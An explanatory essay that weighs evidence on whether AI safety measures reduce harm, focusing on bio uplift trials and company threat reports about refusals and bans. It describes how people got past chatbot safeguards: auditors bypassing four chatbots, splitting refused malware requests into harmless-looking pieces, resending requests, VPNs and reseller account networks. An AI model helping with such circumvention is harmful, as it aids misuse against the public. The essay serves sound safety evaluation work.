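# Do AI safety measures work? Beliefs that are rarely tested, and the evidence on each

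## What would it take to show that a safety measure works?

An AI safety measure is anything that a developer, platform or law adds to an AI system or its surroundings to reduce harm. Most people who use a chatbot have seen several. The chatbot declines some requests, which researchers call a refusal. Small print warns that its answers may be wrong. If a user writes about suicide, a crisis line number appears. Other measures are applied outside the conversation. Platforms label pictures made with AI, developers hide watermarks (signals that a detector can read) in what their models produce, and employers have a person approve an AI system's decisions before they take effect. Developers also test new models for safety and publish the scores.

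There is less evidence that these measures reduce harm than their wide use would suggest. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real-world use among the main difficulties for policymakers. They call society-wide efforts, such as media literacy programmes and tools for spotting AI-made content, "uneven and largely untested". They also explain that measures often come before the evidence because AI systems change quickly and studies take time, so a government that acts early may entrench something useless, while one that waits leaves people exposed. Adopting an untested measure can be reasonable under those conditions, but someone still has to find out whether it worked.

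### Operation, behaviour and harm

A safety measure reduces harm only if it operates as its designers intended, people behave differently because of it, and that change in behaviour leads to less harm. The people whose behaviour has to change vary from measure to measure. They might be a user reading a warning, a forger wondering whether a detector will expose a fake, or a reviewer with the power to overrule the system.

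Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a medical chatbot about the dose of a drug and 200 get a wrong answer. One in five users checks with a pharmacist, and pharmacists catch every error they see, so 160 people take a wrong dose. The developer then adds a disclaimer advising users to check with a pharmacist, and a test confirms that it appears in all 10,000 conversations. If users ignore it, 160 people still take a wrong dose. If it raises the share who check to one in four, the number falls to 150, or falls less if the extra people who check are less likely than others to have a wrong answer. Total harm could even rise if the disclaimer scares some of the other 9,800 people off a medicine they need. The test result is the same in every case, so it can't show whether the disclaimer reduces harm.

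Passing the test does not establish either of the later links, though failing it would have shown that the disclaimer could not help anyone, because it never appeared.

Evaluators of public policy have long worked this way. The UK Government's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex*, part of its official guidance on evaluation, uses the term "causal pathway" for the steps that lead from an activity to the change its planners expect. In AI research, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposed a related division of safety evaluations into three layers, covering what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects the wider systems around it. Those layers are for judging how dangerous an AI system is, whereas the chain of operation, behaviour and harm is for judging whether a safety measure works.

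An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and advocacy centre at Columbia University, distinguishes hazards, meaning the possibility of future harm, from harms that have occurred. It argues that current rules lead each company to reduce the hazards in its own component, a model or an application, without anyone checking whether harm falls overall. It compares this to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The broken levee led to a new flood control system costing $14.5 billion, although weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

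The tests that AI developers describe mostly examine how safety measures operate, not how much harm they prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described how its members assess protections against the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. The stated aim is to verify that each measure achieves its "intended risk reduction". The methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, and bug bounties, which reward people for finding a way past its defences. Assessors consider how easily someone could get round a measure, whether other measures back it up, and how it performs in different settings. Some developers have begun to use such results to estimate the remaining risk. These estimates come closer to measuring harm, but they are still calculations rather than counts of actual events. Bengio and colleagues also report progress in how safeguards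 operate, with attacks succeeding less often than before, though still at a relatively high rate.

For the gravest risks, researchers have a decent excuse for not measuring outcomes directly. They cannot run a trial that waits for a biological attack, so the best they can do is test the steps leading up to one. That excuse does not apply to disclaimers, labels or human review, where the relevant behaviour happens many times a day.

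### How researchers measure an effect

The *outcome* is the harm or behaviour in the world that a safety measure is meant to change. For the medical chatbot, it is the number of wrong doses people take. Because outcomes can be slow or expensive to observe, studies often record a *proxy*, something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome, such as how many users remember the disclaimer or how trustworthy they rate the chatbot. A proxy is useful to the extent that it changes with the outcome, and studies need evidence that it does.

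Even with a count of wrong doses, the developer would still need the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can watch the same user both see and not see a disclaimer, so researchers estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group. The most reliable way to get one is a *randomised controlled trial*, which assigns people by chance to get the measure or not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in caution, health and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the measure. In a *natural experiment*, chance or an outside event assigns people to the groups without researchers arranging it. If a faulty update hid the disclaimer from a random half of users for a month, researchers could compare the two halves afterwards.

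An *effect size* measures how large the difference is. For scores, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. If a disclaimer lowers the average trust rating from 5.0 to 4.8 and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.2 in size, which researchers conventionally call small. For yes-or-no outcomes, they often use an odds ratio, the odds of the event in one group divided by the odds in the other. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

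A *confidence interval* is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. A *null result* is a test result that shows no detectable effect. It rules out large effects only if the study was big enough, and a wide interval indicates that it was too small.

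### The prison visits that were supposed to prevent crime

Scared Straight, a programme for young offenders in the United States, shows what can happen when researchers finally test a measure that everyone expects to help. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive talks to visiting teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to. The talks were meant to deter the teenagers from crime by showing them what prison was like. A television documentary in 1979 reported that 16 of 17 participants had kept out of trouble for three months. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the idea, and one version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant.

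The film offered no comparison group, so viewers could not know how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) gathered the trials that had one, nine in all, with 946 young people in eight states. Eight of the trials assigned participants at random and one assigned them alternately. In New Jersey itself, 41% of the teenagers who visited the prison committed new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not. In an early Michigan trial the figures were 43% and 17%.

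Seven trials reported reoffending in a form the reviewers could pool. The combined odds ratio was 1.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62, so the teenagers who made the visit were more likely to reoffend. If 30 in 100 teenagers would reoffend without a visit, an odds ratio of 1.72 implies that about 42 in 100 would with one. The New Jersey trial had a serious flaw, because three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not follow the random assignment. Without that trial, the odds ratio falls to 1.47, and the interval, 1.03 to 2.11, still excludes 1.

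In the separate trials, all seven odds ratios pointed towards more crime, but five of the confidence intervals included 1. California's trial, with 108 boys, is typical. Police arrested 81% of the boys who went through the programme and 67% of the others, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.86 to 5.09. On its own, that result is compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a fivefold increase in the odds of arrest. Someone reading only that trial could have reported "no significant effect" and missed the pattern in the pooled data.

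Proxy measures were much more favourable. The California boys scored better than the comparison group on all eight measures of attitude. In Illinois, surveys of the participants, their parents and their teachers found unanimous support for the programme, but 17% of participants had contact with the police afterwards, compared with 12% of the comparison group.

*Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) reached a milder conclusion. It pooled 13 studies with 1,536 participants, including some non-randomised comparisons, and counted later follow-ups and self-reported offending as well as official records. Positive numbers meant improvement. The effect on delinquency was close to zero (Cohen's d of −0.019), while attitudes towards delinquency improved moderately (0.46). Results were better at longer follow-ups, but the effect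 on delinquency was still not reliably different from zero.

It is hard to say which analysis is closer to the truth about harm. Randomised trials with official records give the cleaner comparison, but official records miss much crime, and every study in both analyses dates from 1967 to 1992. Neither analysis found that the visits reduced crime. A researcher who had measured only attitudes would have recommended the programme. Petrosino and colleagues report that the response in California to the disappointing trial was to end the evaluation and keep the programme.

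### Eight beliefs about AI safety measures

The table below lists beliefs that developers, platforms or lawmakers rely on widely but that researchers have seldom tested against the outcome. The amount of evidence varies a good deal. Researchers have run controlled experiments on chatbot warnings, for instance, while for other measures there is little evidence except tests of whether they operate.

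| Belief | What people usually measure | What they would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The answers that models refuse to give would have helped someone do harm | How often a model refuses requests from a list of dangerous ones | Uplift: how much the answers raise a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other resources that person has |
| A refusal stops the user | The refusal rate | What users do next, including displacement: getting the same help from another model, tool or person |
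| Disclaimers and warnings make users more careful | Whether the notice appears, and how far users say they trust the system | Whether users check answers and follow wrong advice less often |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human, and crisis-line referrals, protect vulnerable users | Whether the message appears at the right moment | Whether users seek help, and whether distress, dependence and self-harm decline |
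| Labels on AI-made content change what people believe and share | Whether people notice and understand the label | Belief and sharing with and without the label, for true content as well as false |
| Watermarks deter misuse | Whether a detector can still read the watermark after someone edits the content | Whether people make and spread fewer deceptive fakes |
| A human reviewer catches the system's mistakes | Whether the process includes a reviewer | How many errors get past the reviewer and system together, compared with either alone |
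| Better scores on safety tests mean less harm | The scores | Whether models with better scores do less harm once people use them |

A belief may be true even if its right-hand column is empty. An untested measure may turn out to work, so it is a candidate for a trial rather than for replacement, unlike a measure that researchers have tested well and found weak.

The two beliefs about refusals depend on each other. If the user could have found the refused answer with a search engine, it makes little difference whether the refusal stopped anyone. A refusal that withholds real help prevents harm only when the user cannot easily get the same help elsewhere.

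## Would the answers that models refuse to give have helped anyone do harm?

Researchers run experiments to measure uplift, meaning how much the withheld answers would have helped, because refusal rates don't measure it. They give people a task, let some of them use a model, restrict the rest to the internet, and compare how far each group gets. Ideally the model runs with its safety measures switched off, so that it gives the answers it would otherwise withhold. The gap between the groups is then roughly the most that refusals could take away from a user. Real refusals take away less, because models still answer the innocent questions that make up much of any project, and a blocked user can often try a different model.

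Biology is the best-tested case. Early experiments gave little support to the fear that a model could coach an untrained person through making a pathogen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes two of them. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy compared with using the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance.

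Models then became much better at biology exams. By early 2025 one of OpenAI's models was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Luca Righetti recalls in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But these exams test the model alone, not what an untrained person can do in a laboratory with its help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

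Righetti and a team from Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, tested that directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that screen conversations for dangerous content). The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

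Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together simulated rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no teaching or instructions, and chose their materials from an inventory that included things they did not need. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of the three core tasks as its main outcome.

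Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The differences on the individual tasks were not statistically significant either, although the group with models did better on four of the five. Its clearest lead was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory), where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cut-off. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

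Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the cell culture figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that gap does pass the cut-off. This result is a little less trustworthy, because leaving out participants who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22.

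### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the group with models would have given that group the higher success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

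The team planned the trial expecting about 19% of participants to succeed with the internet and 40% with models, far higher rates than it saw. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The trial is good evidence against the large effect the team had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

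Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true effect with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the registered outcome, but it uses much more of the data. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, and a threefold one looks unlikely.

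Most specialists had expected higher completion rates. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% completion with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

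Trials can't measure how often laboratory skill leads to harm, but respondents to the same survey gave rough estimates of the risk. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2% once they knew the result. It rose to 0.7% when Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. These opinions varied widely, but they suggest that informed people expect a fivefold gain in laboratory success to raise the risk of catastrophe by much less than fivefold.

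### Larger gains at a computer

In the same month, February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported contrary evidence. Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to about 17% with models. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

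Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had tried, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On the one set where models didn't help, participants had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hard part, finding the right source. If so, models help novices partly by being very good at finding sources.

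The study is less solid than the size of the effect suggests. Ten people without a science background answered all the written questions, alternating between having models and not having them in a fixed order, not a random one. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did the coding problems, usually one each, and their access to models was assigned at random. Participants also knew whether they had a model, as they did in the laboratory trial, and a few found some of the test questions posted online.

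Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This overstates their measure, which counts anyone whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, including people who never mentioned the subject. The participants were also answering test questions, some of which a model would have had no reason to refuse. The figure does show that safeguards rarely hindered this kind of work, but it is weak evidence of what happens when somebody asks openly for help with a weapon.

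The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, supports the finding on uplift with a separate result. Non-experts wrote plans for a laboratory procedure used to recreate viruses, and those with models had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. A plan counted as feasible if it got a passing score on a ten-point scale, and the Institute checked a selection of plans in a real laboratory to confirm that the scores were meaningful.

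Yet a much larger trial found no such benefit in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little or no relevant education planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with a search engine. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the team's threshold for "material uplift", and the biological plans showed the least sign of it.

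An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when others used it to revise a plan they had already written. A real but smaller benefit would not have counted. The task was also different, because a feasible plan for one procedure is only part of an attack. The technical specialists gave the biological plans that people made with the model an average 7% chance of getting as far as releasing the agent.

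The radiological trial is one of the few cases where researchers have tested whether a safety measure reduces uplift. Amazon ran the trial, then retrained the model and updated its content filter. When it repeated the test, the improvement in people's plans no longer reached the threshold. So for that model and that type of weapon, some of the answers had been helping people write better plans, and withholding them reduced the help. Neither test showed whether a better plan would have led to a successful attack.

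### Knowledge and hands-on skill

Chan and colleagues conclude from the whole body of research that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks. The usual explanation is that physical tasks require *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to handle a delicate sample, but the person still has to do it and notice when it has gone wrong.

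Several observations from the laboratory trial fit this account. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would have trouble spotting.

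Another explanation is that participants used the models poorly. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although this is an obvious way to find out what is wrong with an experiment. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using models. Both experiments therefore measured a person and a model together, and someone more practised with AI might have benefited more. However, participants in the laboratory trial who used models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them lightly.

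A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, illustrates the difficulties. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had an OpenAI model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. In groups this small, a lead that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also stepped in whenever a participant got stuck, which makes the model's effect harder to isolate. After a second attempt, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the internet-only group's final total as three but lists only two successes.

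The team's observations while preparing the pilot are more useful than its results. An early version used a form of ChatGPT with vision and speech, which repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The final version's text-based model did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than it is thought to be. Cell culture was supposed to depend on it, yet more than half of the internet-only group in the trial by Hong and colleagues learned to do it without a teacher. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis that argues researchers have overstated the barrier and shows that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a dangerous virus. A novice may still fail to follow that guidance, but its accuracy removes one of the failures seen in 2025,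 when the models themselves made the mistakes.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the UK AI Security Institute as finding in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. This does not necessarily contradict the Boston trial, where some novices also succeeded at hard tasks, with and without models. Measuring uplift requires the success rate of a comparison group, and the Institute said in its report that it aimed to publish more of this work later.

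### Whose uplift matters most?

All of the laboratory evidence above comes from novices. Critics of these trials argue that experts are the greater danger and will benefit first, because someone with training knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and already has access to equipment. On this view, people with partial expertise will have been using a model's help for some time before a beginner can complete a difficult procedure with it, so trials with novices will detect the danger late. Two past attacks lend this some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

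AI agents, which carry out sequences of steps on their own, strengthen the argument. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that they can "raise the ceiling" by letting an expert test and refine many more designs. A trial that tests whether beginners can follow a known procedure would not detect this effect.

One reason to study novices is that far more people lack biological training than have it, so novices as a group could add more to the risk even if each is much less likely to succeed. Gupta and colleagues give a further reason for excluding experts from their trial, which is that experts can already plan such attacks, so the model would not be what made them dangerous. They point out that under most developers' safety policies, the question is whether a model *newly* enables someone.

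That reasoning is sound for the question those policies address, but it treats people as either experts or novices, when an expert chemist can be a beginner in virology. Chan and colleagues think people in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill such gaps, while specialists will mostly gain speed and breadth. They also note that a small improvement for a well-equipped state programme could matter more than a large one for a lone amateur.

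The disagreement affects what refusals can achieve. A beginner asking for full instructions is fairly easy to recognise, but an expert who needs one missing step may ask a question that looks exactly like legitimate research. A model can then refuse the expert only by also refusing legitimate researchers. Evidence on how much experts gain would show whether preventing that gain justifies turning researchers away, but it is hard to collect. In the essay for METR, Righetti calls for pilot studies to begin now and warns that teams of experts are hard to recruit and that success at new research is hard to define.

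### Cyber attacks and fraud

Much of the testing in computer security measures what models can do by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then substantially exceeded that trend. These results show that models have the capability, but not how much a particular attacker gains over the hacking tools and guides already available.

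An ordinary experiment could show whether the answers that models refuse to give would help people do harm. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a controlled study of defence, in which each participant repairs two flawed programs with a model's help and two without it. They have 30 minutes per program and can search the web throughout. Researchers could use the same design for attack, in a closed environment, and count how many participants break in with and without the model's help.

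The reassuring laboratory result can't be assumed to hold for hacking. Breaking into a computer doesn't require keeping cells alive or learning bench skills, so the physical barrier that seems to have held novices back in Boston is missing. The large gains on computer-based biology tasks may be the closer comparison. The outcome of fraud depends on the victims. A model may help a swindler write a more polished message, but a trial would have to count how many more people are deceived.

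### Newer models and older evidence

The experiments with novices that Hong, Zhang and Romero-Severson led all used models available by the summer of 2025. Newer models have far surpassed them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the most harm the best models could do, and they also expect people to get better at using AI.

Developers have added safeguards without laboratory proof that models help people do harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would make people with a basic technical education better able to create or obtain such weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that was one piece of evidence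 for the decision, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Gupta and colleagues list the result as a 2.53-fold improvement with Opus 4. Opus 4 was also among the models available in the Boston laboratory, where the group with models completed the core tasks no more often than the group without them.

Both findings can be true, since one concerns plans and the other concerns physical work. Given both, reasonable people can still disagree about when models should start refusing. Righetti thinks developers should build and refine their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because good ones take months to develop. The drawback is that models will refuse to answer some scientists whose questions posed no danger.

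By September 2026, Anthropic considered the risk more serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's risk report says that its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" such actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models have not reached the new threshold.

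The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected slower change in the laboratory. After learning the 2025 result, they gave a median prediction that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11% in 2030. If they are right, refusals still withhold little that would help a beginner do laboratory work. However, they had overestimated the models the first time and may now have overcorrected. Repeating the trial with current models would help settle the question. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with the price of a leading biology benchmark.

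## What do people do after a model refuses?

The uplift experiments compared people who had a model's answers with people who didn't. A refusal puts a user in the second group only if they don't then get the answer another way. They can reword the request, start a new conversation, try another company's model, run an open model on their own computer or ask somebody who knows.

### A formula for the harm averted

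A rough formula connects refusals to harm:

> harmful successes averted = attempts × share refused for good × (1 − displacement) × added chance of success from the model's help

An attempt is one person or group setting out to do something harmful and asking the model for help. The share refused for good is the proportion who never get that help from this model, however often they ask. Displacement is the proportion of those refused for good who get equally good help somewhere else. Uplift is the added chance of success, in percentage points.

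Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people make an attempt. Each has a 5% chance of success without the model's help and a 7% chance with it, and the model permanently refuses 90% of them. If nobody finds other help, refusals prevent 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 18 successes, so 52 people succeed instead of 70. If 80% of the refused users find equally good help elsewhere, only 180 people go without help, and refusals prevent 3.6 successes.

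Because the terms multiply, improving one does little good while another is bad. With displacement at 80%, a developer that raised the share refused for good from 90% to 99% would prevent just under 4 successes instead of 3.6. Halving displacement instead would prevent 10.8. But developers have much more control over their own model's refusals than over what other models will answer.

The share refused for good is also different from the refusal rate that developers publish. A refusal rate counts requests, and models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request one day and answer it the next. If a model refused a request nine times in ten, and each try were independent, someone who sent it ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Determined users also don't have to rely on luck. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable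 Attack Plans* (2026) reports that US government auditors triggered the safeguards of four leading chatbots and got past them every time.

Researchers have studied the uplift term with some care. The main evidence on the other terms comes from company reports about banned accounts and one study of chat logs.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes in unusual detail a refusal that seems to have stopped nothing. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom the company links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The six-part plan included amplifying hostile comments about her, sending politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and stirring up anger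 over American tariffs.

The model refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped replying. At the end of the month, the same user asked the model to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out only Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators searched the internet for traces of the campaign. They found a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv that used a hashtag from the status report, along with memes attacking Takaichi. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

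It is unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own computers, so one of those may have given the advice. Or perhaps nobody needed advice, since the user had already drafted the plan. According to the user, the wider effort involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and an organisation of that size loses little when a chatbot declines to comment on a draft. In the formula's terms, either displacement was high or the model's help would have added almost nothing, and we can't tell which from this case.

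The campaign did badly. By late November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found from it had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user wrote that the platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. One could argue that the refusal caused this failure because ChatGPT would have written a better plan.

Another case from the same publication makes that less likely. An operation linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X from different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the audience probably mattered more than the use of AI. If that is true of influence campaigns in general, a model that refuses to write propaganda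 withholds something that matters less than an audience.

OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user kept using ChatGPT for the campaign's paperwork. If the user had taken all of it elsewhere, the company's records would have shown a refusal and nothing after it, the same as if the user had abandoned the campaign.

### Refusals and bans in company threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish regular accounts of the misuse they find. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks misusing its models in under two years, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In the cyber cases it described, OpenAI found that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests". The attackers mostly asked for help with tasks such as debugging code or translating text. OpenAI calls these requests the "gray zone" because innocent people often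 make them too.

A model can refuse every plainly criminal request and still help with most of the work of a crime. One Russian-speaking malware developer had direct requests refused, then asked for separate pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. In a fraud scheme that OpenAI described in February 2026, swindlers posed as lawyers who could recover money that victims had already lost to scams. They most often used ChatGPT to translate their messages.

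OpenAI also found no evidence that its models gave the malware developer anything that public resources could not. This is good news, as the company says, but it also weakens the case for refusals. However, the finding covers only the help the models gave, and the help they refused might have been more valuable.

More worryingly, Anthropic found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, in ways that made them more dangerous. It based this on 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This evidence suggests that AI help is worth withholding from at least some attackers.

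People who are refused by one model can try others. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding operators who used several models. One group of Chinese-speaking users asked its model for help with phishing, then asked what they could automate with DeepSeek. The actor behind an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had run an earlier one that OpenAI disrupted in 2024. But using several models doesn't mean that someone switched because of a refusal, since many people write text with one model and make videos with another for harmless reasons.

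A ban can do more than a single refusal because it cuts the user off from translation and debugging as well as from openly malicious help. Its value depends on how long the user stays away. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI banned more accounts that were trying to make content for the operation, whose operators were also making videos with other companies' tools.

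People can get around even a ban on a whole country. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users who probably worked there and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The models refused some of what they asked for, including personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, and produced much of the rest. Companies that want access on a larger scale can buy it from resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes the resellers' "sprawling networks of fraudulent accounts", in which the other accounts keep working when one is closed.

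A ban would stop only part of some operations' output. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The centre recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. Closing the operatives' ChatGPT accounts did not remove these staff.

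Threat reports can't show deterrence, so the evidence above isn't enough to conclude that refusals and bans are weak. The reports describe only misuse that a company caught on its own product and chose to write up. They leave out people who gave up after a refusal, as well as people who took their project to another model. The first group would suggest that refusals work and the second that they don't, but the company has the same record of both.

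Anthropic's 832 accounts were also selected, from a larger number it banned in the same period, because they had enough detail for a thorough analysis. A user who made one bad request and left would rarely provide that much. Trends are hard to interpret too, since a rise in bans could come from more misuse or from better detection. Each company sees only its own users, as the June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledged.

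Anthropic (2025) called its protections against misuse "generally effective" in a publication about criminals who had got round them. It may well have been right, but the cases it described neither support nor refute the claim.

In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), investigators try to judge how much more harm each actor did with AI than they would have done without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. This is the right thing to measure, but the investigators can observe each actor only with AI, so they have to make an educated guess about the harm without it. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Someone would have to follow the operators after they left to find out what the bans achieved.

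### When chance decides who gets a refusal

A fair test compares similar users, some of whom get a refusal while others get an answer. A company could randomise who gets refused, but it would then have to answer some requests that its rules forbid. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found a natural experiment that avoids this problem. Models respond partly at random, so chance sometimes determines whether a user gets a refusal or an answer.

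One user asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 for a story in which a character from the Disney film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The request appears word for word in ten conversations. The model refused nine times and complied once, so the request itself can't explain the difference.

Kireyev took conversations from two large public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which cover 15 models released up to April 2025. The analysis had four steps:

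1. A separate AI model judged whether the first answer in each conversation was a refusal.
2. Kireyev kept only the conversations whose opening message an automated moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, because models rarely refuse anything else.
3. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after that first answer.
4. Kireyev compared refused conversations with answered ones that began with very similar requests.

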